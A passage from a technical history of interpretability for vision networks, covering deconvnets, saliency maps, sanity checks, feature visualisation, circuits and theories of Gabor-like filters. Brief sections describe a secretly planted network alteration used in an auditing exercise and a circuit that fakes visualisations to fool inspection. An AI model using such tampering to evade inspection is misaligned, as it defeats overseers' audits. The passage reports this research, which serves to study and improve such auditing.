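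Zeiler and Fergus then used the pictures to change the network. AlexNet's first-layer filters covered very high and very low frequencies but few in between, and the second layer showed aliasing, false patterns that appear when a program samples an image too coarsely. They reduced the first-layer filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and moved them 2 pixels at a time instead of 4. They also noticed during training that a few first-layer filters dominated the rest, so they capped the size of the weights. On the contest's five-guess measure, the error rate of a single network fell from 18.1 percent in their copy of AlexNet to 16.5 percent. Some of this gain may have come from the new network's denser connections in three middle layers.

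This is the best early example of using inspection to guide a network's design. The diagnosis also relied on older knowledge, since the designer of a Gabor filter bank would check for aliasing and gaps in frequency coverage.

Many older vision systems were designed with an explicit mechanism for matching parts, such as the left eye in one picture of a face with the left eye in another. A convolutional network has no such mechanism, so Zeiler and Fergus also tested whether training had produced something equivalent. They covered the same part of the face in five pictures of dogs and measured how consistently the network's features changed. In the fifth layer, the changes were more consistent for eyes and noses (inconsistency scores of 0.067 to 0.079) than for random patches (0.107), which suggests some matching of parts. By the seventh layer the difference had nearly disappeared. Five dogs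 are a small sample, but the test could have found no matching.

They also slid a grey square across photographs and recorded how the network's classification changed. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face but not the ball beside it, the classification changed to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the most active fifth-layer unit responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the classification depended most on the wheel. So knowing what a network's most active unit responds to may not be enough to predict how the network will classify an image.

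### The gradient of a class score

The second paper came from Oxford's Visual Geometry Group, which had entered the 2012 ImageNet contest with designed features. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a case in which the explanation is easy. If the score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight indicates how much that pixel matters, just as the weights of a linear classifier do for HOG's 3,780 numbers. A deep network's score S is a much more complicated function of the image I. But for images very close to a given photograph I₀, a weighted sum is a good approximation:

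S(I) ≈ w · I + b, with w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

The saliency map shows the absolute value of w at each pixel, or the largest of the three absolute values if the photograph is in colour. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network, using the same calculus as training, but to find how the score would change if a pixel changed rather than how the loss would change if a weight did. A bright spot marks a pixel where a small change would affect the score, but the decision does not necessarily rest on that pixel.

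Simonyan and colleagues tested the maps by using them to locate objects in the 2013 contest. Their error rate was 46.4 percent, although the network had learned only from the names of the objects. The group's 2012 entry, which used hand-designed features and learned from examples with the object's position marked, had an error rate of 50.0 percent on the same data. The maps therefore contained information about position, but they were not the best way to find it, since the winner's error rate was 29.9 percent.

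They also showed that the deconvnet computes almost the same thing as the gradient. The two differ only where the network replaces negative numbers with zero. The gradient blocks the backward signal if the unit's input was negative in the forward pass, while the deconvnet blocks it if the backward signal itself is negative. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) found that the deconvnet did not produce sharp images for the higher layers of a network without max-pooling. Its alternative, guided backpropagation, blocks the signal in either case and produces much sharper images.

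The researchers and their questions came largely from vision, but the methods also had other sources. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) traces the saliency map to work by David Baehrens and others on explaining the decisions of classifiers in general. Zeiler and Fergus took the deconvnet from their earlier research, where they had used it to learn features from unlabeled images.

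### Making an image to suit a unit

Simonyan and colleagues' other technique produces an image from scratch. The program starts with a blank image, keeps the network's weights fixed and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase

S(I) − λ‖I‖²

where the second term penalises extreme pixel values and λ sets how strongly. They maximised the raw score for a class because a program can raise the final probability of "dog" merely by suppressing every other answer. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues had introduced this kind of gradient ascent in 2009. Applied to a unit inside the network, it is now called feature visualisation.

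Simple gradient ascent mostly produces noise. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe fine, meaningless patterns that strongly activate a unit but don't occur in photographs, and attribute them partly to pooling and to filters that move several pixels at a time. To get recognisable images, researchers add restrictions, called regularisation. One kind penalises differences between neighbouring pixels or blurs the image at every step, though this also suppresses real edges. Another shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. A third uses a separate model of what photographs look like. This gives the most realistic results, but it may be unclear which details come from the network under study and which from the other model.

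A single image can also be misleading. One unit's image showed eyes and the top of a dog's head. But when the program had to produce several different images for the unit, some contained no eyes, and fur texture seemed a better description. The photographs that activated the unit included one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture to fur.

### Tests of the pictures

For several years people judged these methods largely by how convincing the pictures looked. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a survey by Hadji and Wildes, calls this a major limitation, because the people judging a method were usually the ones who had invented it.

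*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for these maps. The first replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down. If a map explains what the network has learned, the map should change. The second compares maps from a properly trained network with maps from one trained on images with shuffled labels, which it can only memorise.

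Plain gradient maps passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, and its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Some other methods, such as integrated gradients, gave mixed results. Integrated gradients adds up gradients over a series of scaled versions of the image. Its map still showed the outline of a bird after many layers had been randomized. The pattern of positive and negative values was scrambled almost as soon as randomization began, but a person looking at the map could easily have missed that change.

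The maps that failed looked strikingly like the output of an ordinary edge detector, which involves no training and no network. Adebayo and colleagues explained why with a model that has a single random 3-by-3 filter. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are switched on. This pattern stays the same across a smooth area and changes at an edge, so edges appear in the map although nothing has learned to find them. Anyone who sees edges in a picture of a trained network therefore has to rule out that the method or the convolution itself put them there. (One of the measures they used to compare maps was HOG.)

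The verdict on guided backpropagation is less certain than it first seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images and the task. It used pictures of two objects, only one of which determined the label. Both plain and guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and the maps looked different for a random network. But nobody knows what the correct map would be for ordinary photographs.

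Feature visualisation went longer without a comparable check. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues first showed that someone with access to a network can fake its visualisations. They added a small circuit that distinguishes photographs from the artificial images produced during gradient ascent. On photographs, a unit for feathers still responded to feathers, but its visualisation could show a doughnut or the Mona Lisa. When they modified the whole last layer this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

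The test on an unaltered network matters more, because few networks have been sabotaged. It compared the activity that a class's visualisation produced in each layer with the activity produced by photographs of the same class. In the first two thirds of the layers, the two were about as dissimilar as photographs of unrelated classes. They became more alike only in the last third. The visualisation excites the final unit, but apparently by a different route from photographs. The test covered only units in the last layer, where the correct class is known.

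Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what such images can guarantee. Suppose we know which images give a unit's highest and lowest outputs, and what those outputs are, and want to predict its response to a new image. If we guess the midpoint, we are never wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks in general, no way of reading the visualisations guarantees a smaller error, because another network with the same extremes can respond quite differently to other images. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that visualisations usually mislead. It also treats understanding a unit as being able to predict its response, which is a stricter standard than being able to say roughly what the unit responds to. Geirhos and colleagues advised using visualisations to form hypotheses about a unit, and other evidence to confirm them.

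Researchers still use these methods, and sometimes they also run the checks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which introduces an image classifier meant to be easier to interpret, applied the layer-by-layer test to its own saliency maps, which changed substantially.

### Circuits and the safety motive

Doubts about saliency maps also helped shape the next approach, mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) report in *Mechanistic?* that Chris Olah, who had worked on feature visualisation at Google and then moved to OpenAI, coined the term to distinguish his work from saliency methods. He wanted to know what each unit computes and how the weights produce that computation.

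Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) set out this programme in *Zoom In* as three claims, which they called speculative. The first is that features are the basic units of a network, that each corresponds to a direction (one neuron or a weighted combination of neurons in a layer), and that people can understand them.

The second claim is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand. For example, one unit in the vision network InceptionV1 responds to curves of a particular orientation. It receives input from a simpler curve detector through a 5-by-5 grid of weights, and the positive weights form a curve, so the unit responds strongly when short pieces of curve line up. This analysis resembles the decompositional rule extraction of the 1990s, which also inferred a unit's function from its weights, but it is applied to networks whose inputs are images.

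The third claim, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. Most people already accepted that training regularly produces Gabor-like filters in the first layer, and Olah and colleagues reasoned that later features might recur as well. They had found curve detectors in several vision networks but called this evidence anecdotal. They compared their claims to three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, one of which was badly wrong.

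The first claim already had a known problem, which was that a single unit can respond to several unrelated things. One InceptionV1 unit, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected units each respond to five unrelated things, the weight between them may represent 25 different relations. Researchers later developed sparse autoencoders largely to separate such mixtures.

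*Zoom In* takes cell biology and neuroscience as its models, and treats a trained network as an organism to investigate. AI safety is a clearer motive in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 post by Evan Hubinger, who stresses that it is his own interpretation of Olah's views. In this account, the most important use of interpretability is auditing: checking what a system has learned before it is deployed, and discarding it if it has learned something dangerous. Olah's team practised with a game in which one researcher secretly altered a network, for instance so that it labelled pictures containing both a cat and a dog as rifles, and another had to find the change without looking at the network's errors.

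### Inspection and design

The second use in Hubinger's list is "deliberate design", in which researchers would understand why their systems work and use that knowledge to build better ones, instead of trying many techniques and keeping whatever scores well. Rahimi and Recht asked for something very similar in 2017, and Zeiler and Fergus had also complained about trial and error. Olah compared current practice to building bridges by piling up wood without ever having seen anyone analyse a bridge's structure. Another use, which Hubinger calls "microscope AI", is studying a trained network to learn about the world. Elad had a similar aim, since he wanted to understand photographs more than networks.

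Interpretability research has a different order of priorities from the older work on features. Hermansky wanted knowledge that engineers could use in the next recogniser, and vision researchers wanted to be able to explain why they had built each part as they had. Most interpretability researchers start with a finished network and try to find out what is in it. They can succeed without finding any principle for building the next system. The older researchers seldom had to ask what their features contained, because they already knew what they had put into them.

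It is well documented that the interpretability work of 2013 came out of computer vision. Fergus and Zisserman were vision researchers, the Oxford group moved from designed features to networks within about a year, and Zeiler and Fergus explained their reasons in terms of insight and design. *Peering into neural networks* (Hardesty, 2017) reports that vision researchers at MIT later developed Network Dissection, a method for labelling units. The work on circuits is linked to this earlier research mainly by subject matter and tools. Olah studied vision networks and used feature visualisation, but his stated motives were different. His idea of deliberate design resembles that of the designers of HOG and SIFT, but I know of no evidence that he took it from them.

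Speech research is also connected to early interpretability work, though less closely. James Glass, who had worked on speech recognition at MIT since the 1980s, co-wrote some of the first studies that used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity to test what information it contains. His co-author Yonatan Belinkov wrote a 2018 dissertation on networks for translation and speech recognition. Probing developed mainly among language researchers, and according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), it is now often considered a mechanistic method.

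In 2021 the circuits researchers turned from vision to language models, and the ties to the older fields weakened further. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that many newcomers came from outside language research, or from outside machine learning, often because they feared that AI threatened human survival. Gradient-based attribution, which Olah had wanted to leave behind, came back into use. Language researchers complained that the newcomers kept reinventing methods that were only about five years old. Newcomers who had missed the probing studies of 2017 were unlikely to be responding to Hermansky's 1998 essay.

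## Mathematical reasons why training yields edge and band-pass filters

The most widely accepted example of universality is the Gabor-like filter, which appears in the first layers of networks with different architectures and training photographs. Several proposed mathematical explanations attribute these filters to the photographs, the network's architecture or the task. If one of them is right, people can state a purpose for some filters that nobody designed, which would partly answer the objection that learned features are opaque.

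### Waves from a ring of pixels

If the average brightness is subtracted from every pixel in a large set of photographs, the covariance of two pixels is the average product of their values. It is high for neighbours, which tend to have similar brightness, and lower for pixels far apart. We assume stationarity, which means that the covariance depends only on the distance and direction between the two pixels, not on where they are in the picture.

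A ring of four pixels illustrates the consequence. In this example, each pixel has variance 1, a covariance of 0.5 with each neighbour and 0.2 with the pixel opposite. The rows of the covariance matrix are (1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5), (0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5, 1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.5, 1). Each row is the previous one shifted one place to the right, with the last number wrapping round to the front, which makes the matrix circulant.

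An eigenvector is a pattern that the matrix rescales but does not otherwise change, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. It also measures how much the images vary along that pattern. This matrix has four:

- (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 2.2
- (1, 0, −1, 0), with eigenvalue 1 − 0.2 = 0.8
- (0, 1, 0, −1), also with eigenvalue 0.8
- (1, −1, 1, −1), with eigenvalue 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2

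Multiplying the matrix by (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (0.8, 0, −0.8, 0), which is 0.8 times the original pattern. All four patterns are waves sampled at four points: a constant, a cosine and a sine that go through one cycle around the ring, and a wave that goes through two cycles.

The values 0.5 and 0.2 affect only the eigenvalues. On a ring of N pixels with covariance c(d) at distance d, multiplying the matrix by the wave e^(2πikn/N) gives, at position m,

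Σₙ c(n − m) · e^(2πikn/N) = e^(2πikm/N) · Σ_d c(d) · e^(2πikd/N)

The last sum does not contain m, so it is a constant, the eigenvalue. The wave keeps its form because shifting a wave only changes its phase.

Some kinds of training find these patterns. A linear network trained to compress a patch into a few numbers and then reconstruct it minimizes the squared error by keeping the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which are called principal components. On the ring, the constant pattern alone accounts for 2.2 of the total variance of 4, or 55 percent.

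Real photographs are only roughly stationary, because the sky is usually at the top and a passport photograph has a face in the middle. But a convolutional filter slides over every position, so its training averages over patches from the whole picture, which evens out most of these differences between positions. A real patch also has borders instead of wrapping around, so its eigenvectors are only approximately waves.

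### Where the window comes from

A wave fills the whole patch, whereas a Gabor filter fades out towards the edge of the patch. Hadji and Wildes (2020), in *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters*, multiply the wave by a bell-shaped window to get a Gabor-like filter. The window also makes the filter band-pass, so that it responds to a band of frequencies around the wave's frequency instead of that frequency alone. The band gets wider as the window gets narrower.

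Hadji and Wildes derive the waves from the layout of the network instead of from photographs. Convolving a wave with any filter returns the same wave multiplied by a number, so waves are eigenvectors of convolution. They conclude that convolutional layers at every depth will learn windowed waves, whatever the training data. They cite 1986 work by Ralph Linsker in which oriented filters emerged from random noise. They also fitted Gabor-like functions to every convolutional filter in three standard vision networks. In AlexNet, the median fitting error was below 0.04 in the first layer and below 0.02 in later ones.

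The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Waves are eigenvectors of convolution with any filter, including the random filters a network has before training, so this property cannot by itself make training produce stripes. Hadji and Wildes add that training favours filters that can represent any input, but many other sets of filters can do that. The fits are also weak evidence in the deeper layers. Many of those filters are 3 by 3 grids, and a stripe pattern with adjustable direction, wavelength and width can approximate many sets of nine numbers. Hadji and Wildes judged the size of the errors by adding noise to a perfect filter, but fits to untrained filters would have been a better comparison.

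A filter's window is limited partly because engineers choose a grid of, say, 11 by 11 pixels, and the filter cannot extend beyond it. But a Gabor filter also fades out inside the grid and has a single orientation, and the covariance matrix explains neither property. If the statistics are the same in every direction, vertical and horizontal stripes of the same width have equal eigenvalues, and any mixture of the two, such as a checkerboard, has the same eigenvalue.

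### Sparse coding and independent components

Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, explain that the covariance fixes the strength of each wave in a photograph but not its phase, the position of its crests. Scrambling the phases makes the picture look like noise, although the covariance stays the same. People can still recognise the picture if the strengths are evened out and the phases are kept. An edge is a place where waves of many frequencies line up in phase, so a method that uses only covariances has no information about edges.

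Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, had illustrated the problem a year earlier. The principal components of photographs look identical to those of noise that has the same wave strengths and random phases. Their own method, sparse coding, describes an image patch I as a sum of patterns φᵢ with coefficients aᵢ, and looks for the patterns that make this cost as small as possible:

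E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first term is the squared difference between the patch and its reconstruction, summed over all pixels. With this term alone, all sets of patterns that can reproduce every patch would be equally good.

The second term penalizes descriptions that spread over many patterns. One choice of penalty is S(x) = log(1 + x²). With the scaling constant σ set to 1, two coefficients of 1 have a total penalty of 2 log 2, about 1.39. A single coefficient of √2 has the same sum of squares but a penalty of only log 3, about 1.10. The constant λ sets how much accuracy is traded for a shorter description.

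Training alternates between two steps. For each patch, the program keeps the patterns fixed and finds the coefficients with the lowest cost. It then moves each pattern slightly towards the part of the patch that the reconstruction missed, in proportion to that pattern's coefficient. Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American northwest. After about 400,000 patches, the great majority of the patterns were local stripes with one orientation, and together they covered the range of positions, orientations and widths.

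The learned patterns matched the cells that Hubel and Wiesel had found in visual cortex well but not exactly. The patterns responded to a frequency band of 1.1 octaves on average (an octave is a doubling of frequency), compared with about 1.5 for the cells. They were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, while the cells' filters were about twice as long as they were wide.

Olshausen and Field also checked that their method does not produce stripes from every kind of image. It learned single pixels from artificial images composed of a few isolated pixels, and gratings from images composed of a few gratings that filled the patch. This is evidence against explaining Gabor-like filters by a network's layout alone, though their program was not a convolutional network.

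Bell and Sejnowski arrived at similar filters with a different goal. They wanted filters whose outputs are statistically independent, so that knowing one output doesn't help predict another. Removing the covariances between outputs is not enough, because infinitely many sets of filters do that, including principal components. Their method, independent component analysis, selects among these sets using the whole distribution of the outputs.

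Bell and Sejnowski trained their model on 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels and obtained filters that were local and mostly had one orientation. The outputs were usually near zero and occasionally very large. Kurtosis, a measure of how common such extreme values are, was 10.04, compared with 3.74 for principal components. Most of the filters were very thin edge detectors. Filters of many different widths appeared only when they used images that Olshausen had already filtered, so some of the detail depends on how researchers prepare the photographs.

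Both methods give a striped filter a purpose that an engineer could have written down in advance. Photographs contain many edges, so filters that match edges give a short description of a photograph with little repetition. HOG's block normalisation has the same kind of justification, but nobody had to think of the striped filter beforehand.

### Efficient codes for sound

If the statistics of a sound do not depend on time, the ring argument leads to pure tones that never end. Speech engineers were already using these tones in the Fourier transform. But clicks and consonants start and stop, so an efficient description also needs filters that are local in time.

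Smith and Lewicki (2004), in *Learning efficient auditory codes using spikes predicts cochlear filters*, described a recording as a sum of short waveforms, each of which can occur at any moment and strength. Their program finds the waveform and moment that best match the recording, subtracts that piece, and repeats on the remainder until the next piece would be weaker than a set cut-off. The cut-off keeps the number of pieces small, much as the second term does in sparse coding. The program then adjusts the waveforms to reduce what is left over.

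Smith and Lewicki started with 30 waveforms of random noise and trained them on spoken sentences. All 30 became band-pass filters with a sharp onset and a gradual decay. They compared these filters with ones that physiologists had estimated from the auditory nerves of cats. For 25 of the 30, the correlation with a nerve filter was above 0.8, and for the other five it was above 0.5.

These correlations somewhat overstate the similarity, because Smith and Lewicki picked the most similar nerve fibre for each waveform and aligned the two by hand. It is harder for selection to explain the agreement across the whole set. The waveforms' centre frequencies were spaced roughly logarithmically, and their bands widened with frequency at the same rate as in the nerve. A mel filterbank has the same general layout.

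For approximate descriptions of speech, at 10,000 to 20,000 bits per second, the learned waveforms also had about twice the fidelity of a Fourier transform or of wavelets, another standard set of local waves. Above 60,000 bits per second they did much worse than either. Training on music produced longer waveforms, so the result depends on the training sounds. Stilp and Assgari (2015) extended an earlier analysis by Lewicki from American English to 14 languages, so the match with the auditory nerve is unlikely to be specific to English.

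Černocký worried that copying the ear might only mean copying its limitations. Smith and Lewicki's result is somewhat reassuring, since a program given no information about ears arrived at filters similar to the ear's because they describe speech efficiently. They may not be the best filters for recognising words, though, as recognition requires discarding most of what an accurate description keeps.

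### Networks trained on labels

In *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, Chowers and Weiss (2022) measured how sensitive the first layers of ordinary image classifiers, which are not trained to describe images economically, are to each frequency. Networks that started from different random weights ended with almost identical sensitivity profiles (correlations of 0.97 to 0.99), and the sensitivity was highest at medium frequencies.

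Chowers and Weiss found that networks trained on random labels, which leave nothing about objects to learn, developed nearly the same frequency profile as networks trained on true labels (correlations of 0.90 to 0.96). Deep networks also performed almost as well when the first layer was frozen at its random starting weights, apparently because later layers made up for the random filters. Both findings contradict the natural guess that medium frequencies are favoured because they are the most useful for recognising objects, since low ones vary with the lighting and high ones contain noise.

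Their explanation comes from a simplified network with no nonlinear steps. After t training steps, its sensitivity to the i-th principal component is proportional to

[1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ] / λᵢ

where η is the step size and λᵢ² is the variance of the patches along that component. The ring of four pixels shows how this works. With η = 0.1, the sensitivities to the constant, the one-cycle wave and the two-cycle wave are 0.15, 0.09 and 0.04 after one step, so the lowest frequency leads. After 15 steps they are 0.66, 0.80 and 0.58, and the middle frequency leads. With unlimited training they would approach 0.67, 1.12 and 2.24, which would cancel the correlations between pixels completely. Real training stops well before that.

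The formula assumes that the labels are uncorrelated with each component. Chowers and Weiss found correlations close to zero in two collections of photographs. The formula also fitted the profiles of standard nonlinear networks very well. However, it covers only frequency, so mixing the filters with one another can destroy every Gabor-like shape without changing the profile.

These results weaken the case that first-layer filters have a known purpose in a classifier. Dalal and Triggs could say what block normalisation was for partly because detection got worse when they changed it. The corresponding change to learned filters barely reduced deep networks' performance. The mathematics explains what causes the filters' frequency profile, but not what the filters contribute to recognition. Because training on random labels produces the same profile, finding it in a network is not evidence that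 the network has learned anything about objects.

*Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022) examined why filters become local when training uses labels. It used fully connected networks, in which every unit receives every pixel. The units developed local filters that repeated at different positions on artificial images with suitably non-Gaussian higher-order statistics. Fully connected networks do not develop such filters when they learn to classify ordinary images, so the locality of filters in practical vision networks comes at least partly from engineers, who restrict each filter to a small grid of pixels.

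In *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025) worked out when a single unit develops a localized filter as it learns to tell signals with short-range correlations from signals with long-range ones. If the pixel values cluster at two extremes, like black and white, the largest weights grow fastest and the filter shrinks to a local bump. If the values are Gaussian, the filter becomes a wave. Their equation predicted exactly where the bump would form in 26 of 28 runs.

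This unit does not always learn a local filter from non-Gaussian data. When extreme values were too common, it learned waves, whereas independent component analysis found local filters in such data. The statistics that produce a local filter therefore depend on the learning method. The theory also does not fully explain Gabor filters, because the bumps have no preferred orientation.

### Symmetry beyond the first layer

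Stationarity is a symmetry of the data, whereas *Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) starts from a symmetry of the network's output, such as staying the same when the input shifts. On the ring, (x₁ − x₃)² + (x₂ − x₄)² stays the same however far the ring turns, and its weights are the waves (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1). Marchetti and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the weights of such a network must be waves, or a generalisation of waves for symmetries other than shifts. The proof does not use image statistics, but it applies to complex-valued weights, which few practical networks use. Marchetti and colleagues also note that it does not cover local filters such as Gabors.

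The theory of how such waves arise during training is most advanced for arithmetic that wraps round like the hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Networks trained on this task turn each number into an angle and add the angles using trigonometric identities. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) predicts how the waves appear one after another. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) extends the theory to longer sequences and other operations, where networks learn the most important waves first. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) analyses how the waves emerge when a network combines two inputs with a simpler encoding.

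A theory of this kind predicts the family of features a network will learn, but not always which of them a particular unit will learn. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), several frequencies compete within each unit, and the random starting weights determine which one dominates. Finding out what a given unit responds to therefore still requires inspecting it.

Most of the mathematical arguments apply only to the first layer of a vision network. The second layer takes the first layer's channels as input, and these have no natural order, so channel 17 is no closer to channel 18 than to channel 40. Shift symmetry therefore still holds across the image but not across the channels. The weights across channels largely determine whether a unit responds to a curve, a corner or a texture, and they cannot be derived from the covariance of photographs alone. An argument that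 works equally well for random labels also cannot explain why training would produce a dog detector.

The same mathematics can apply to data other than images if the data have the right symmetry. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that how often two months occur near each other in text depends mainly on the time between them. The months therefore form a ring, their co-occurrence matrix is nearly circulant, and a program that learns a list of numbers for each word from these co-occurrences places the months on a circle. For four seasons with the ring's covariances, the two middle eigenvectors would give the coordinates (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Years lie on a line instead of a ring, but the theory again predicts waves, with slightly different frequencies.

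These predictions also matched the internal activity of large language models. The months still formed a circle when Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence between two months, because words such as "ski" also carry information about the season. Their proof covers only the simpler programs that learn from pairs of words. The word "May" is ambiguous, and when a language model's prompt makes clear that it means the month, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from one layer to the next. The theory does not yet explain how the later layers do this.

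## The first layers of trained vision networks

The mathematics applies best to the first layer, which is also the easiest to inspect. Later layers require more interpretation, and what people find in them depends more on the methods they use.

### AlexNet's 96 filters

Krizhevsky and colleagues published a picture of all 96 filters in AlexNet's first layer, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colour channels. Many are striped patches of various orientations and widths, much like Gabor filters, and others are coloured blobs. Because the picture includes every filter, they cannot have picked only the ones with clear patterns.

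The filters form two groups of 48, one largely colourless and the other largely coloured. The network was too large for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one graphics processor, so Krizhevsky and colleagues put half the filters on each of two processors and let each half of the second layer read only the channels on its own processor. In every training run, whatever the random starting weights, one group formed on each processor, although the processors could swap roles. Krizhevsky and colleagues attribute the split to the restricted wiring. Someone who saw only the finished filters might well have looked for the cause in the photographs or in human colour vision.

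The first layer has 96 × 11 × 11 × 3 = 34,848 weights, about 0.06 percent of the network's 60 million. It does a larger share of the arithmetic, roughly 15 percent, because it applies each filter at 55 × 55 = 3,025 positions, which takes about 105 million multiplications per image. More than half of the network's weights, about 38 million, are in a single later layer that connects every input to every unit, and those weights do not form pictures that a person could recognise.

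How many of the 96 filters a person can name depends on the method. Network Dissection compares the image regions where a unit is most active with regions that people have labelled, and measures overlap as the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together. For the first layer of a close copy of AlexNet, a results page from MIT CSAIL, the lab that developed the method, lists only 13 of 96 units with an overlap of at least 0.04. Most of the labels are colours such as "red" or textures such as "veined", and one unit matched "sky". A person would call many of the remaining units edge detectors, but the method has no label for an edge of one orientation.

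### Five layers of InceptionV1

In 2020 Chris Olah and others at OpenAI sorted the 1,056 units in the first five layers of InceptionV1 into families. The layers have 64, 64, 192, 256 and 480 units. For each unit, the researchers looked at feature visualisations, photographs that activated it, and the weights connecting it to the layers before and after. They described the families as ad hoc and gave some units only a few minutes of attention.

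In the first layer, detectors for lines and for contrasting colours make up 85 percent of the 64 filters, according to *Distill*, an article about the survey in the newsletter Dynamically Typed. By the third layer, line detectors account for about a quarter of the units, alongside detectors for tiny curves, corners and textures. The fifth layer has more than a dozen complex families, including detectors for circles, small heads and the boundaries of objects. Many other units in that layer have no simple description. Some seem to be early steps toward detecting parts of animals but still respond to many other things.

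Olah's group called the first-layer filters of InceptionV1 messy compared with those of other networks. They guessed that the training signal had reached the early layers only weakly, since InceptionV1 predates batch normalisation and other techniques that make deep networks easier to train.

We can see what a striped filter responds to from its weights, but we have to look at the next layer to find out what the network does with the response. Gabor-like filters usually come in pairs, in which one filter's weights are the other's multiplied by −1. The network replaces negative outputs with zero, so a filter that responds to a dark-to-light edge outputs zero for a light-to-dark edge in the same place, while its partner responds to that edge. Some second-layer units add up the outputs of both partners and of other filters with similar orientations, so they respond to an edge whichever side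 is darker and tolerate small shifts in its position. The second layer's filters are only one pixel wide, so each connection is a single weight, and we can read directly from the weights how a unit combines the first layer's outputs.

HOG also ignores which side of an edge is brighter, so in this case training reproduced a step of a hand-designed calculation as well as a filter. Researchers could recognise that step only by examining the connections.

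Knowing what a unit responds to can also mislead us about what later layers use it for. Some fourth-layer units respond to triangles, but later units often seem to use these units just as detectors of several edges at once. Olah's group assumed that training creates a feature only if later features need it. This assumption is doubtful for the first layer, since Chowers and Weiss found that deep networks do almost as well when that layer's weights stay random.

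Some units in the survey had no name because they mix several features. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, returned to the same five layers with sparse autoencoders. These approximate a layer's activity x at one position in the image as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where each dᵢ is a direction, a fixed combination of units, and training keeps most of the strengths fᵢ(x) at zero. The method is a relative of the sparse coding that Olshausen and Field used on photographs, with units in place of pixels.

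Gorton found that one second-layer unit, which Olah's group could not categorise, contributes to detectors for brightness gradients in several orientations, detectors for colour contrasts and shift-tolerant edge detectors. Gorton also found detectors for curves in orientations that no single unit covers. Another unit, which responded to curves in two very different orientations, separated mainly into two features that each respond to one of the curves and one that responds to both. The feature for both curves weakened when Gorton penalised active features more heavily, which suggests that the first separation was incomplete.

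Gorton checked each feature against images that activated it at ten different levels, because the images that activate a feature most strongly can make it look more specific than it is. The results are still selected examples, and Gorton did not try to show how typical they are.

### Filters in deeper layers

Hadji and Wildes fitted windowed waves to learned filters and offered the results as evidence that such waves occur at every depth. For AlexNet, 95 percent of the errors were below 0.15 in the first layer and below 0.04 in later ones. The worst fits were to filters that were nearly flat or had no visible structure, which they attributed to a failure of training. The smaller errors in later layers may not indicate better fits. Hadji and Wildes do not mention rescaling the filters to a common magnitude, and later layers usually have smaller weights, so an equally poor fit there would produce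 a smaller error.

In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) came to the opposite conclusion about ordinary convolutional networks, including VGG and ResNet. They displayed random samples of filters from all layers and saw no structure. Both observations can be correct because most of these filters are only 3 by 3, and a striped pattern can fit such a small filter well even when a person sees no structure in it.

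Paul Gavrikov and Janis Keuper collected more than 1.4 billion such filters from hundreds of networks for *CNN Filter DB* (2022). The filters were fairly similar across the groups they compared, and the most specialised ones were in the last layers. Networks too large for their task had many filters that were mostly empty or differed little from one another, which a display of selected filters would not show.

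Babaiee and colleagues did find clear patterns in depthwise-separable networks, a newer design. An ordinary convolutional layer has a separate filter for every pair of input and output channels, so 100 channels in and 100 out require 10,000 filters. A depthwise layer has one filter per input channel, or 100 in this example. A second step then mixes the channels using 100 × 100 single weights, so all the spatial patterns are in the 100 filters.

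They gathered more than a million trained filters of 7 by 7 pixels and as many of 5 by 5, from networks of several designs. They left out the first layer of each network, where they expected the familiar Gabor-like filters, and sorted the rest as follows:

1. Subtract each filter's average and scale the filter to length 1.
2. Train an autoencoder, a network that here compresses each filter to a single number between 0 and 1 and then reconstructs the filter from it.
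3. Reconstruct filters from 500 evenly spaced numbers, and label by hand the intervals in which they look alike.
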